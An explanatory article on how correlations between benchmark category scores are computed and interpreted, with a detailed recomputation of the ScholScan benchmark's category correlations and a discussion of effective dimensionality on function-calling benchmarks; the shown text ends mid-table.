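# Correlations among benchmark category scores, and whether the categories measure separate skills

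## How category scores are correlated across models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Its makers usually sort the questions into categories, such as school subjects, types of error or kinds of coding task, and publish a score for each category alongside the total. Readers tend to treat each category score as a measure of a skill. A model that scores 80% in Algebra and 66% in History seems better at algebra, and a benchmark with nine categories seems to test nine abilities.

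Category labels only reflect how somebody sorted the questions, so nine labels may cover two abilities, or one. To find out, researchers borrow a method from psychology that Charles Spearman introduced for intelligence tests in 1904. They collect the category scores of many models, measure how closely the scores in each pair of categories rise and fall together, and often merge the categories that are strongly correlated. It is harder to tell whether the merged groups are skills, and the answer depends largely on what a correlation is.

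### Two correlations worked by hand

Correlations between categories come from a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per category. In this invented example, each entry is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 62 |
| B | 50 | 85 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 95 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 97 | 58 |
| E | 80 | 98 | 66 |

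Pearson's correlation, the older of the two common measures, uses each model's distance from the mean score in each category. The mean in Algebra is 60, and the five models are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 points from it. The mean in Geometry is 84, and the same models are −39, 1, 11, 13 and 14 points from it. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the products gives 780 − 10 + 0 + 130 + 280 = 1,180. This sum is large and positive when models that are above average in one category are also above average in the other. It also grows with the spread of the scores, so the formula divides it by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances (1,000 for Algebra and 2,008 for Geometry). The result is 1,180 / 1,417, or about 0.83, on a scale from −1 to 1.

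Spearman's correlation is the same calculation performed on ranks. From lowest to highest, models A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in Algebra and 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 in History. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences here are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Five models are far too few for this figure to be reliable, a problem that also arises with the benchmark ScholScan.

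Algebra and Geometry rank the models in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is exactly 1, while Pearson's is 0.83. The difference comes from saturation in Geometry. Model B scores ten points more than model A in Algebra and forty more in Geometry, but model E scores ten points more than model D in Algebra and only one more in Geometry, because there are hardly any geometry questions left to get right. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores are to a straight line, and the relationship curves near the top of the scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, uses rank correlations for this reason. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) adds that some models affect Pearson's correlation more than others, depending on the size of their scores. In the invented table, model A alone contributes 780 of the 1,180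 in the numerator of Pearson's formula.

Ranks also hide the size of the gaps between scores. In Geometry, the one-point gap between D and E counts as much as the forty-point gap between A and B, yet on a test of a hundred questions, two more correct answers would put D ahead of E.

### Differences between models, and what happens inside one

Each model contributes only one pair of scores to the correlation between two categories, so estimating that correlation takes many models, however many questions each one answered. It is easy to overcount the observations when each model has several rows of scores. The correlations in *DevBench* (2026), a code completion benchmark, are based on 54 rows, but these come from nine models tested in six programming languages each, and the six rows for one model are hardly independent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026)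 addresses a related problem, that models from the same family tend to score alike, by resampling whole families when computing confidence intervals.

A correlation across models therefore describes how models differ from one another. Suppose all five models in the table read English equally well. They need that ability for every question in every category, but it doesn't affect the correlations because it doesn't make their scores differ. If researchers added a fourth category on which all five models scored 90, its correlation with the other categories would be undefined, because every score would equal the mean and the denominator would be zero.

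Psychologists have argued about the same limit in human testing. A latent variable, such as intelligence, is one that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from a pattern of scores. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that such a variable can explain why Einstein scores higher than John, but not how Einstein arrives at an answer. They imagine him completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps, and treating it as one would commit the fallacy of division, which is the mistake of assuming that a property of a population is also a property of each member.

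Borsboom and colleagues argue that a pattern found across people does not make the same pattern likely within each person. They cite simulations in which Molenaar and co-workers generated artificial people with different latent structures, some with one variable, some with two and so on. A model with one or two latent variables still fitted the group's data very well. For height, differences between people do match changes within a person, so someone wearing platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody had shown such a match for intelligence.

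Weinberger (2015) disagreed, arguing that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom, replying in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the criticism with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. That point applies to AI whoever is right about the word "cause". A correlation of 0.83 between Algebra and Geometry does not show that any of the five models solves both kinds of problem by the same internal means. Developers who gather a lot of algebra for training may also gather a lot of geometry, or larger models may simply be better at both, a possibility that matters greatly on the Open LLM Leaderboard. One mechanism may also serve two categories in every model yet add nothing to their correlation, because it works equally well in all the models. For a language model, the counterpart of the platform shoes is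 further training, and developers can run that experiment.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Even two categories that draw on the same ability will not correlate at 1, because every score contains some luck. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus an error. For a benchmark category, the true score is the accuracy a model would reach on an unlimited number of questions of the same kind. If the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores, the variance of the observed scores across models is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from the true scores.

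The number of questions in a category gives a first estimate of the measurement error in its score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats a category score as the average of q right-or-wrong answers, assuming for simplicity that the questions are equally hard. The standard error of this average is √(p(1 − p)/q), where p is the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 50%, that is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.0025, and the reliability is 0.0025/0.005 = 0.5, which means that half the variance in the observed scores is due to chance.

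Four times as many questions would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the reliability to 0.8. With only ten questions, the reliability would be 0.09. The 19 subtasks that Kearns analysed from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, contain between 146 and 750 questions each. For models at 50% accuracy with the same spread of true scores, reliability would therefore range from 0.59 to 0.88 within this one benchmark. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which estimates finely divided abilities of language models, reports that weak correlations between an estimated ability and accuracy on the questions linked to it often occur where there are fewer than ten such questions.

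The formula √(p(1 − p)/q) can overstate or understate the error in a model's score. It somewhat overstates the chance error when questions differ in difficulty, but it also leaves out every source of error other than the questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes other sources that have no close parallel in human testing, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the settings under which the model runs. For comparison, it reports that reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 are common for established psychological instruments.

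Spearman worked out in 1904 what unreliability does to a correlation, and William Revelle's textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets out the derivation. Errors that are independent of each other and of the true scores add nothing, on average, to the products in the numerator. They do inflate both variances in the denominator. The correlation therefore shrinks by a known factor:

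observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two categories have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The expected observed correlation is then 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.49. A reader who sees 0.49 will probably think the categories measure two loosely related skills, although the models' true scores are close to interchangeable.

The formula can also be used in reverse to correct an observed correlation for noise. Dividing 0.49 by 0.548 gives 0.9 again. Specialists disagree about how freely to make this correction. Revelle's chapter cites Schmidt and Hunter, who would correct all measures, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who prefer to include the error in an explicit model of the scores. The correction is no more accurate than the reliabilities used to calculate it, and if those are too low, it can produce a correlation above 1.

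### Ceilings, floors and the choice of models

The reliability of 0.5 in the example depended on both the test and the spread of the models' true scores. If that spread had been 0.15, the same hundred questions would have had a reliability of 0.9. So anything that narrows the spread makes correlations smaller.

Correlations can be low when the questions are so easy that all the models score near the maximum. Developers train reward models to grade other models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) correlates scores on common benchmarks with the later quality of the reward model. It finds relatively low correlations for the Chat category, where all the models scored between 90% and 95%, leaving little variation to correlate. A test can become less informative well before every model nears the maximum. For the five benchmarks on which Zhu's *The Price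 of Intelligence* (2026) has answers to individual questions, each test is least informative about the strongest models that took it.

Floors cause the same problem as ceilings, because when all the models are guessing, their ranking is due to chance. In multiple-choice tests the floor is well above zero. A model that guesses between two options will get about half the questions right, and the BIG-Bench Hard subtasks offer from 2 to 19 options.

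Selecting models of similar strength can also lower the correlation between two categories, even when the questions are of suitable difficulty. Suppose that a model's true score in each category is the sum of a general part, which is the same in both, and a part specific to that category. Across a broad set of models, let the general part have a standard deviation of 0.15, and let each specific part and the noise in each score have a standard deviation of 0.05. The shared variance is then 0.0225 out of a total of 0.0275, and the observed correlation is 0.82. If only models of similar strength are kept, so that the general part has a standard deviation of 0.05, the shared variance falls to 0.0025 out of 0.0075 and the correlation falls to 0.33. The questions and the categories' relation to the general part are unchanged.

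Epoch AI describes this contrast in its own data. Its results for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Its results for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released after December 2024, and models from so short a period may well rank differently on two tests. *The Price of Intelligence* reports an extreme case in which accuracy on one benchmark correlates at only 0.21 with the models' estimated capability among models in a narrow band of ability.

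The choice of models can even change the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.635 between scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about short narratives) across a curated set of 188 models. The correlation is positive on the full leaderboard that contains those models, largely because the two sets have different mixes of small and large models. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models it covers.

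### From a table of correlations to factors

Three categories give only three correlations, but twelve give 66, which are hard to take in at a glance. To summarize such a table, researchers posit a few latent skills that would produce the whole pattern. They model these skills as factors, which are unobserved variables that account for the correlations among the scores. In the simplest version, each score is a multiple of one factor plus a remainder specific to that score. The multiplier, called the loading, measures how strongly the score is linked to the factor.

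Revelle's chapter works through an example with four tests that load on one factor at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (loading 0.9) | 1.00 | | | |
| Test 2 (loading 0.8) | 0.72 | 1.00 | | |
| Test 3 (loading 0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.00 | |
| Test 4 (loading 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

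In practice the analyst starts from the correlations and estimates the loadings from them. In this example we know there is only one latent variable, yet Tests 3 and 4 correlate at just 0.42. A test's reliability in this model is its squared loading, which is 0.49 for Test 3 and 0.36 for Test 4. Correcting for unreliability means dividing the observed correlation by √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.

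That result assumes that all variation in scores not explained by the factor is noise. If some of that variation in Test 4 reflected real knowledge of its subject, the test's reliability would be higher than 0.36 and its corrected correlation with Test 3 would be lower than 1. The correlations in the table would be the same in either case, so distinguishing them requires a separate estimate of reliability, for instance from giving the models a second set of questions of the same kind.

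Many studies of AI models use principal components instead of factors. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what is left. Kearns points out that this amounts to a factor model in which the remainders are zero, so noise and the quirks of single tests end up in the components. For the four tests, the factor accounts for 57.5% of the total variance, while the first component accounts for about 67%. A factor also stands for a supposed common cause of the scores, whereas a component is a sum calculated from them, so calling a component an ability requires a separate argument.

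Both methods require a decision about how many dimensions to keep. Random data also produces components, and the first is always the largest. Parallel analysis therefore generates many random tables the same size as the real one and keeps only the components or factors that are larger than their random counterparts. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied it to twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The component sizes add up to twelve, the number of benchmarks. The largest was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total, while the largest component in 95% of the random tables was below 1.79. The second was 0.91, below the corresponding random threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps only one dimension for these benchmarks.

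The scores may have further components that are too weak for parallel analysis to retain. The method sets a high bar when there are few rows, because chance alone then produces sizeable components. Zhu also tried to predict each of four benchmarks of paid or practical work from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors raised this to 81%. The gain is small and vanished with some prediction methods, but with the methods that fitted best it was larger than chance would explain.

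### The two inferences

People who publish category correlations mostly want to conclude either that two highly correlated categories measure one skill or that two weakly correlated categories measure separate skills. *DevBench* sorts code-completion tasks into six categories and reports correlations between them from 0.16 to 0.74. The highest is between understanding the purpose of code and continuing a pattern in it, which *DevBench* interprets as a sign that both require semantic reasoning. The lowest is between understanding the purpose of code and using programming libraries correctly, supposedly because knowledge of libraries is a different capability. The paper cautions that these are relations between aggregate scores, not a formal model of latent abilities.

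A high correlation between category scores does not by itself show that the categories measure one skill, because other things can make models' scores rise and fall together. Including a wide range of models will do this, as will a third variable such as model size or a shared answer format, which matters in a comparison of 56 benchmarks. Noise in the individual scores is less of a concern here, since independent errors pull a correlation towards zero.

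Apart from separate skills, the most obvious explanation for a low correlation between categories is noise. Ceiling effects, floor effects and a narrow choice of models can also lower it. Other causes are unrelated to the spread of scores. Desai and colleagues observe that when two reasoning tests disagree, one may be a bad test, or both may be good tests of different things that were given the same name.

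Sometimes the correlation table limits how much of a low correlation noise can explain. If errors in different categories are independent, no two categories can correlate more highly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In *DevBench*, purpose understanding correlates at 0.74 with one category and library use at 0.58 with another, so their reliabilities must be at least 0.55 and 0.34, the squares of those correlations. Correcting the 0.16 correlation between purpose understanding and library use with these minimum values raises it to about 0.37. The estimate is shaky because it rests on only nine models, but noise in the category scores alone would not explain so low a correlation if both categories measured the same skill.

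## ScholScan: nine error categories merged into five skills

*DevBench* interprets its correlations but keeps its six categories, while *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) merges its categories into skills. The paper's benchmark, ScholScan, came out in March 2026 and tests whether multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can find mistakes in scientific papers. It has 1,800 questions on 715 papers, sorted into nine types of error. The correlations between those types come from only eight models, so ScholScan is useful for seeing how much a small score table can support.

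### What the benchmark measures

A typical question asks a model to assess a paper's methods section for measurement problems, without hinting at what or where they are. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions in three ways. It planted errors in accepted papers by editing several passages at once, extracted errors from public reviews of rejected conference submissions, and edited papers to misreport a work they cited. Ten experts then discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 drafts and revised 1,541 of the 1,800 they kept.

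A model scores zero on a question if it misses the target error. If it finds the error, its score depends on how much of the evidence it located and how many steps of the reference reasoning it reproduced. Reporting unrelated errors lowers the score, by 19% for two and about 85% for four. A model that tends to list every possible complaint will therefore lose points in all nine categories, which raises the correlations between them regardless of which skills the questions require.

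The table gives the nine categories under shortened names, with the "core latent skill dimensions" to which Li and colleagues assign them.

| Category | What is wrong with the paper | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A key term is vague or has several meanings | Research concept comprehension |
| Design | The study could not isolate the effect even with unlimited data | Research concept comprehension |
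| Sampling | The sample does not support claims about the population | Experimental process modeling |
| Measurement | The measure does not capture the intended concept | Experimental process modeling |
| Data handling | Processing introduces bias, for example by tuning on test data | Experimental process modeling |
| Computation | Arithmetic, units or notation are wrong, or a variable has no definition | Formal reasoning and symbolic computation |
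| Inference | Conclusions exceed or contradict the evidence | Causal inference |
| Citation | Statements about the same quantity or source conflict | Referential alignment and linguistic consistency |
| Language | Ambiguous or inconsistent wording changes the meaning | Referential alignment and linguistic consistency |

Li and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between the categories, once with the papers supplied as page images and once with text extracted by optical character recognition. They base the five skills on the image results because they think text extraction artificially inflates the correlations. With images, they report "consistently low correlations" between Computation and the other categories and conclude that mathematical reasoning requires relatively distinct skills. They also find no strong correlation between Design and the three categories about experimental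 procedure, so they group Design with Definitions.

### Recomputing the correlations

The paper reports every model's category scores, so anyone can redo the calculation. The full calculation for Computation and Data handling follows, using image-input scores ranked from lowest to highest.

| Model | Computation | Data handling | Rank in Computation | Rank in Data handling | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
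| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 10.2 | 15.1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.8 | 26.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The squared rank differences add up to 38.5, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 38.5 / (8 × 63) = 0.54. This formula assumes no ties, and Mistral and Gemma tie in Computation, but Pearson's formula applied to the ranks also gives 0.54. Applying Pearson's formula to the ranks for every pair of categories gives 36 correlations.

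| | Definitions | Design | Sampling | Measurement | Data handling | Computation | Inference | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.98 | | | | | | | |
| Sampling | 0.64 | 0.69 | | | | | | |
| Measurement | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 | | | | | |
| Data handling | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.95 | | | | |
| Computation | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.54 | | | |
| Inference | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.77 | | |
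| Citation | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | |
| Language | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The correlations still support part of the paper's interpretation. Computation has the lowest average correlation with the other categories, 0.66, while pairs without Computation average 0.80. Definitions and Design have the highest correlation of any pair. Sampling, Measurement and Data handling also correlate strongly with one another, at 0.86 to 0.95.

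"Consistently low" is harder to defend, since Computation correlates with Inference at 0.77, the average for the whole table. The last merger, of Language with Citation, also looks odd. Language correlates with Citation at 0.83 and with Inference at 0.92, yet Li and colleagues left Inference on its own. Six of the other seven categories have a higher correlation with Language than Citation does.

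Li and colleagues may have calculated their correlations somewhat differently. They show them as a coloured grid, with a scale marked at 0.5 and 1.0, and describe the correlation between Computation and Language under text input as "moderate". For the same eight models, the published text scores give a correlation of 0.93. Across all fourteen models tested on text, leaving out the weakest as the paper does, the correlation is 0.76, which fits "moderate" better. Rounding in the published scores could change a tie or two, but it could not turn a moderate correlation into 0.93.

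### How much eight models can show

A correlation calculated from eight models estimates the one that a much larger set of similar models would give. To measure how far off the estimate might be, statisticians first convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a scale on which the sampling error is roughly symmetrical. In *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, Bonett and Wright (2000) proposed an improved standard error for z when r is a Spearman correlation, √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)), where n is the number of models.

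For r = 0.54 and n = 8, z is 0.60 and the standard error is 0.48. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.33 to 1.54, which converts back to a 95% confidence interval for r of about −0.32 to 0.91. The approximation is rough with so few models, but a better one would not make the interval narrow. The interval includes zero and two of the five correlations inside the merged groups, 0.83 and 0.86.

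A significance test leads to a similar conclusion. Eight models can be ranked in 40,320 orders, all equally likely if two categories are unrelated. Fewer than 5% of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.738 in either direction. The correlation of 0.54 is below this critical value.

The correlation of 0.54 between Computation and Data handling does not show that they measure separate skills. The test compares 0.54 with zero, but hardly anyone expects two categories of error-finding to be unrelated. The merger should be judged by whether 0.54 is lower than the correlations inside the merged groups. Even if the true correlation were 0.8, about one in six sets of eight models would give 0.54 or less.

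Testing many pairs makes both kinds of mistake more likely. Nine categories form 36 pairs, so even if all the categories were unrelated, we would expect one or two pairs to pass a 5% test by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With eight models, that raises the critical value from 0.738 to about 0.95. In the image-input table, 25 pairs pass the first threshold, but only two pass the second: Definitions with Design, and Measurement with Data handling.

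The same arithmetic applies to low correlations, though papers rarely correct for it there. Among 36 estimates this imprecise, some will be well below the rest even if every true correlation is the same. Picking out the lowest ones afterwards and explaining them as distinct skills therefore risks mistaking chance for a real difference. The eight correlations involving Computation also all use the same eight Computation scores, so they are not independent evidence, and one unusual score can lower them all.

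How many models would be enough? Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, and researchers want an 80% chance of ruling out 0.8 with a 5% test. On the z scale these values are 0.549 apart, and the required number is

n = 3 + ((1.96 × 1.149 + 0.84 × 1.061) / 0.549)² ≈ 36

where 1.149 and 1.061 come from the standard errors at 0.8 and 0.5. That treats 0.8 as a known value. If it is itself an estimate from a separate set of models, each set needs about 67. Estimating both correlations from the same models usually takes fewer than that, because part of the sampling error is common to both and cancels out. ScholScan's authors tested 15 models in all, nine of them with images.

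Even detecting that a correlation is above zero takes more than eight models. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from a research unit in Cambridge, quotes a rule that a sample of 8/r² gives at least 80% power for Pearson's correlation. By this rule, a correlation of 0.54 requires 28 models, and eight would be enough only for a correlation of 1.

### The influence of single models

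In the worked calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contributes 16 of the 38.5 points of disagreement. It ranks first in Data handling and fourth from the bottom in Computation. Without it, the correlation between the two categories rises from 0.54 to 0.70.

The effect on the paper's main conclusion is larger. Across the remaining seven models, Computation's average correlation with the other categories rises from 0.66 to 0.81, while the average for pairs without Computation falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Computation would no longer stand out, and Sampling, which would have the lowest average at 0.65, might have become the "relatively distinct" skill instead.

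A claim about how models' skills are organised in general should not depend on one model, although there is no good reason to leave Gemini out and its weakness in Computation could be genuine. Relying on Gemini is a further problem because it drafted the questions, which may have helped it in some categories more than in others. The experts' revisions would have reduced any such advantage.

Two of the eight models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, are closely related and have similar average scores (9.9 and 10.2). NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a statistical reference tool, lists independent observations among the assumptions behind its Spearman calculations, and these two models are probably not independent. The table therefore contains somewhat less information than eight unrelated models would provide, and the intervals calculated above are, if anything, too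 narrow. Desai and colleagues' method of resampling whole model families would account for this, but with so few families it would mostly confirm how uncertain the correlations are.

The correlations also depend on which of the related models is left out. Without the ordinary Doubao model, Inference and Citation scores put the other seven models in the same order, so their correlation rises from 0.76 to 1. Language then correlates with both at 0.95, so merging it with Citation no longer looks odd. The gap between 0.92 and 0.83 was mostly due to the ordinary Doubao model, which came third from the bottom in Citation and third from the top in Language. The gap is therefore weak evidence against ScholScan's grouping, just as the low Computation scores are weak evidence for it.

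Li and colleagues left a ninth model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, out of the correlations. It scored zero in seven categories with images and was last or joint last in all nine. Including it would add nothing to the disagreement between Computation and Data handling, but the formula would divide the same 38.5 by a larger number, and the correlation would rise to 0.68. Excluding a model that can barely do the task is reasonable, but that decision alone lowers the correlation by 0.14.

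Several of the remaining models are not much stronger. Of the 72 scores used for the image correlations, 22 are below 3 out of 100. Categories average about 200 questions, so one perfect answer is worth about half a point. Grok 4, Mistral and Gemma score 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5 in Definitions, so a single perfect answer could change their order. Such floor effects usually lower correlations, but weak models can also raise them by scoring at the bottom of every category. Without Grok 4, Mistral and Gemma, the correlation between Computation and Data handling drops to −0.10, but that leaves only five models.

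Low scores don't fully explain Computation's position. Language scores are even lower (0 to 7.4), but Language has one of the highest average correlations in the table, 0.84.

Grading adds another source of error. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to analyse the answers and checked its work by having two other models grade 200 questions. They conclude that the evaluation is robust, and the models' average scores do look similar under each grader. The correlations are less stable. Across the five models with image input that were included in the check, Computation and Data handling correlate at 0.70 when Qwen3-32B is the grader and at 0.30 when Gemini 2.5 Flash is.

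Computation may be especially hard to grade, because a mathematical mistake can be described correctly in many ways. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested newer models on 29 equation and proof errors in published papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half, far more than models had found when the test was introduced. The paper attributes the improvement partly to the newer models and partly to a grader that accepts mathematically equivalent descriptions.

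The near-zero scores came from 2025 models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found between 61% and 81% of planted errors, depending on the system and the field. The best result on numerical errors in astrophysics papers, 91%, came from a system that wrote and ran short Python programs to check the numbers. Access to such tools could change which models do well on computation errors without changing how well they reason about formulas. Correlations from newer models that score well above zero might be quite different from ScholScan's.

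### Does text extraction inflate the correlations?

Li and colleagues argue that OCR damages figures and formulas, making questions that depend on them unanswerable. Models then have less chance to show how well they reason across text and images, and the categories appear more alike than they are. They therefore base the five skills on the image results alone.

The average correlation rises with text input, but only from 0.77 to 0.80. Of the 36 pairs, 20 go up, 14 go down and two stay the same. The explanation works best for the seven categories other than Computation and Language, where the average rises from 0.78 to 0.89. It works worst for Computation, which has the most formulas to lose and whose average correlation with the other categories is 0.66 with images and 0.65 with text.

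That average is stable, but individual correlations change a lot. Computation's correlation with Language rises from 0.67 to 0.93, while its correlation with Inference falls from 0.77 to 0.26. Li and colleagues suggest that models read flattened formulas more like ordinary language. That would explain the rise, but not why the correlation between Inference and Language, which both consist largely of prose, falls from 0.92 to 0.36. The small sample of eight models is again a more likely explanation. Adding the six other models tested only on text raises the correlation between Computation and Inference from 0.26 to 0.60.

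A question on which every model scores zero does not separate the models, so unanswerable questions would not inflate correlations by themselves. The argument holds only if the questions still answerable from text also draw on a more uniform set of abilities. That could be true, but better scores could instead explain the higher correlations. The eight models average about 9 points with images and 14 with text. Larger differences between models are easier to distinguish from noise, which raises correlations.

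Switching from images to text also changes how the models rank. Grok 4's average rises from 4.0 to 20.8, while Llama 4 Maverick's falls from 7.0 to 2.3. Some of the image correlations may therefore reflect how well each model handles long sequences of page images, a skill the nine categories were not designed to separate. A more direct test would separate questions that need a figure or formula from those that do not. If the authors are right, text extraction should raise correlations mainly between categories with many questions that need a figure or formula.

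### What the categories mean

Li and colleagues based the five skills on more than the correlations. They name each skill after the main competence that its categories seem to require, and they state that the five are not mutually exclusive because many questions involve overlapping abilities. Expert judgement about what a question requires is legitimate evidence, and having only eight models doesn't weaken it. But it supports a claim about the tasks, not about how models' abilities vary.

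On those grounds, keeping Computation separate is sensible. It takes algebra to notice that a vector of one length cannot split into two parts with a greater total length, and few other categories require algebra. The paper also cites the models' poor performance on these errors, but low scores don't show that a category measures a separate skill. A category could be 15 points harder for every model and still rank them identically. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, gives an example of such a gap. Across eleven models, the average model found 50% of known issues in formal results and 35% of overclaims in prose. Those averages don't show whether the models that were good at one were also good at the other.

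Merging Citation with Language is also reasonable given their content. One of ScholScan's Citation errors is a drug dose given as 1.5 mg/kg in one figure and 15 mg/kg in another. One of its Language errors is an acronym that changes from LCSF to LCS-F and then LCFS. To catch either, a model has to compare mentions of the same thing in different parts of a paper. But it has to do the same to catch a Definitions error, in which a paper gives three incompatible widths for a "promoter region" of DNA. By that standard, Definitions could belong with Citation and Language, and the recomputed image correlations of 0.83 and 0.86 would seem to confirm it.

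The boundaries between categories also depend partly on judgement. In one example from ScholScan, Gemini classified an error as Inference because a study's conclusions overstated its findings. The reviewing expert considered it a Citation error, since the study described the same protein structure in conflicting ways, and discarded the question. Such decisions affect which scores go into each category, and so can affect the correlations between them.

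The merger of Sampling, Measurement and Data handling is the best supported by content, since all three concern how researchers carried out a study. They also correlate highly with one another under both kinds of input, between 0.86 and 0.95. The case for merging Definitions and Design rests more on their correlations of 0.98 and 0.95, because an ambiguous term and a design that cannot isolate an effect are rather different problems. Even so, the text results give little reason to prefer this pairing, since Definitions correlates just as highly with Measurement and Citation.

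Neither kind of evidence justifies the name "causal inference". ScholScan's Inference category includes any conclusion that exceeds or contradicts the results. In one example, a paper presents its method as a general one for learning from graphs but tests it only on anomaly detection. A model can recognise that overstatement without reasoning about causes, and a single category score cannot show whether the models that find it are also good at detecting unsupported causal claims.

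## Function calling, exam subjects and coding tasks: category counts against measured dimensions

ScholScan's correlations came from only eight models, but scoring more models is not enough to show how many skills a benchmark covers. *BenchScope*, by Tommy Sha and Stella Zhao, analyses 22 benchmarks, most of them with more than a hundred models. It measures 1.5 dimensions for a benchmark with 20 categories, 1.1 for one with 14, and 29 for one with a single label. These figures were calculated at different levels of detail, and much of the 29 is noise.

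### Effective dimensionality

A table of correlations breaks down into principal components, each with a size, λ. Effective dimensionality condenses these sizes into one number:

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three categories that all correlate at 0.9 have components of size 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The sizes add up to 3 and their squares to 7.86, so the effective dimensionality is 3²/7.86, or about 1.15. Three uncorrelated categories have three components of size 1, which gives 3²/3 = 3. The formula comes from physics, where it is called the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as "softer" than counting the components above zero. If n components are equal and the rest are zero, the result is n, and shrinking one of the n equal components gives a value between n − 1 and n.

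For k categories, the squared sizes add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation table. The formula therefore simplifies to k / (1 + (k − 1)m), where m is the average squared correlation between categories. Effective dimensionality depends only on k and m, so it has every ambiguity that the correlations have. It also falls quickly as the correlations rise. Fourteen categories that all correlate at a modest 0.5 have an effective dimensionality of only 3.3. Sha and Zhao call it a screening statistic, not a literal count of skills.

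### Function calling: 20 categories, seven groups

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can turn a request, such as playing a song, into a correct call to a piece of software. Its categories differ partly in structure. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that a "simple" question offers one function and requires one call, while others offer several functions or require several calls. The benchmark's makers say it also tests whether models can abstain and reason in stateful, multi-step agentic settings.

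Sha and Zhao correlated the 20 categories across 109 models and grouped them by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each category in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. They defined the distance between two categories as 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation. For the distance between two groups, they used average linkage, which takes the average distance over all pairs with one category from each group.

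| | Python | Java | Parallel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.84 | | |
| Parallel calls | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| Abstaining | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

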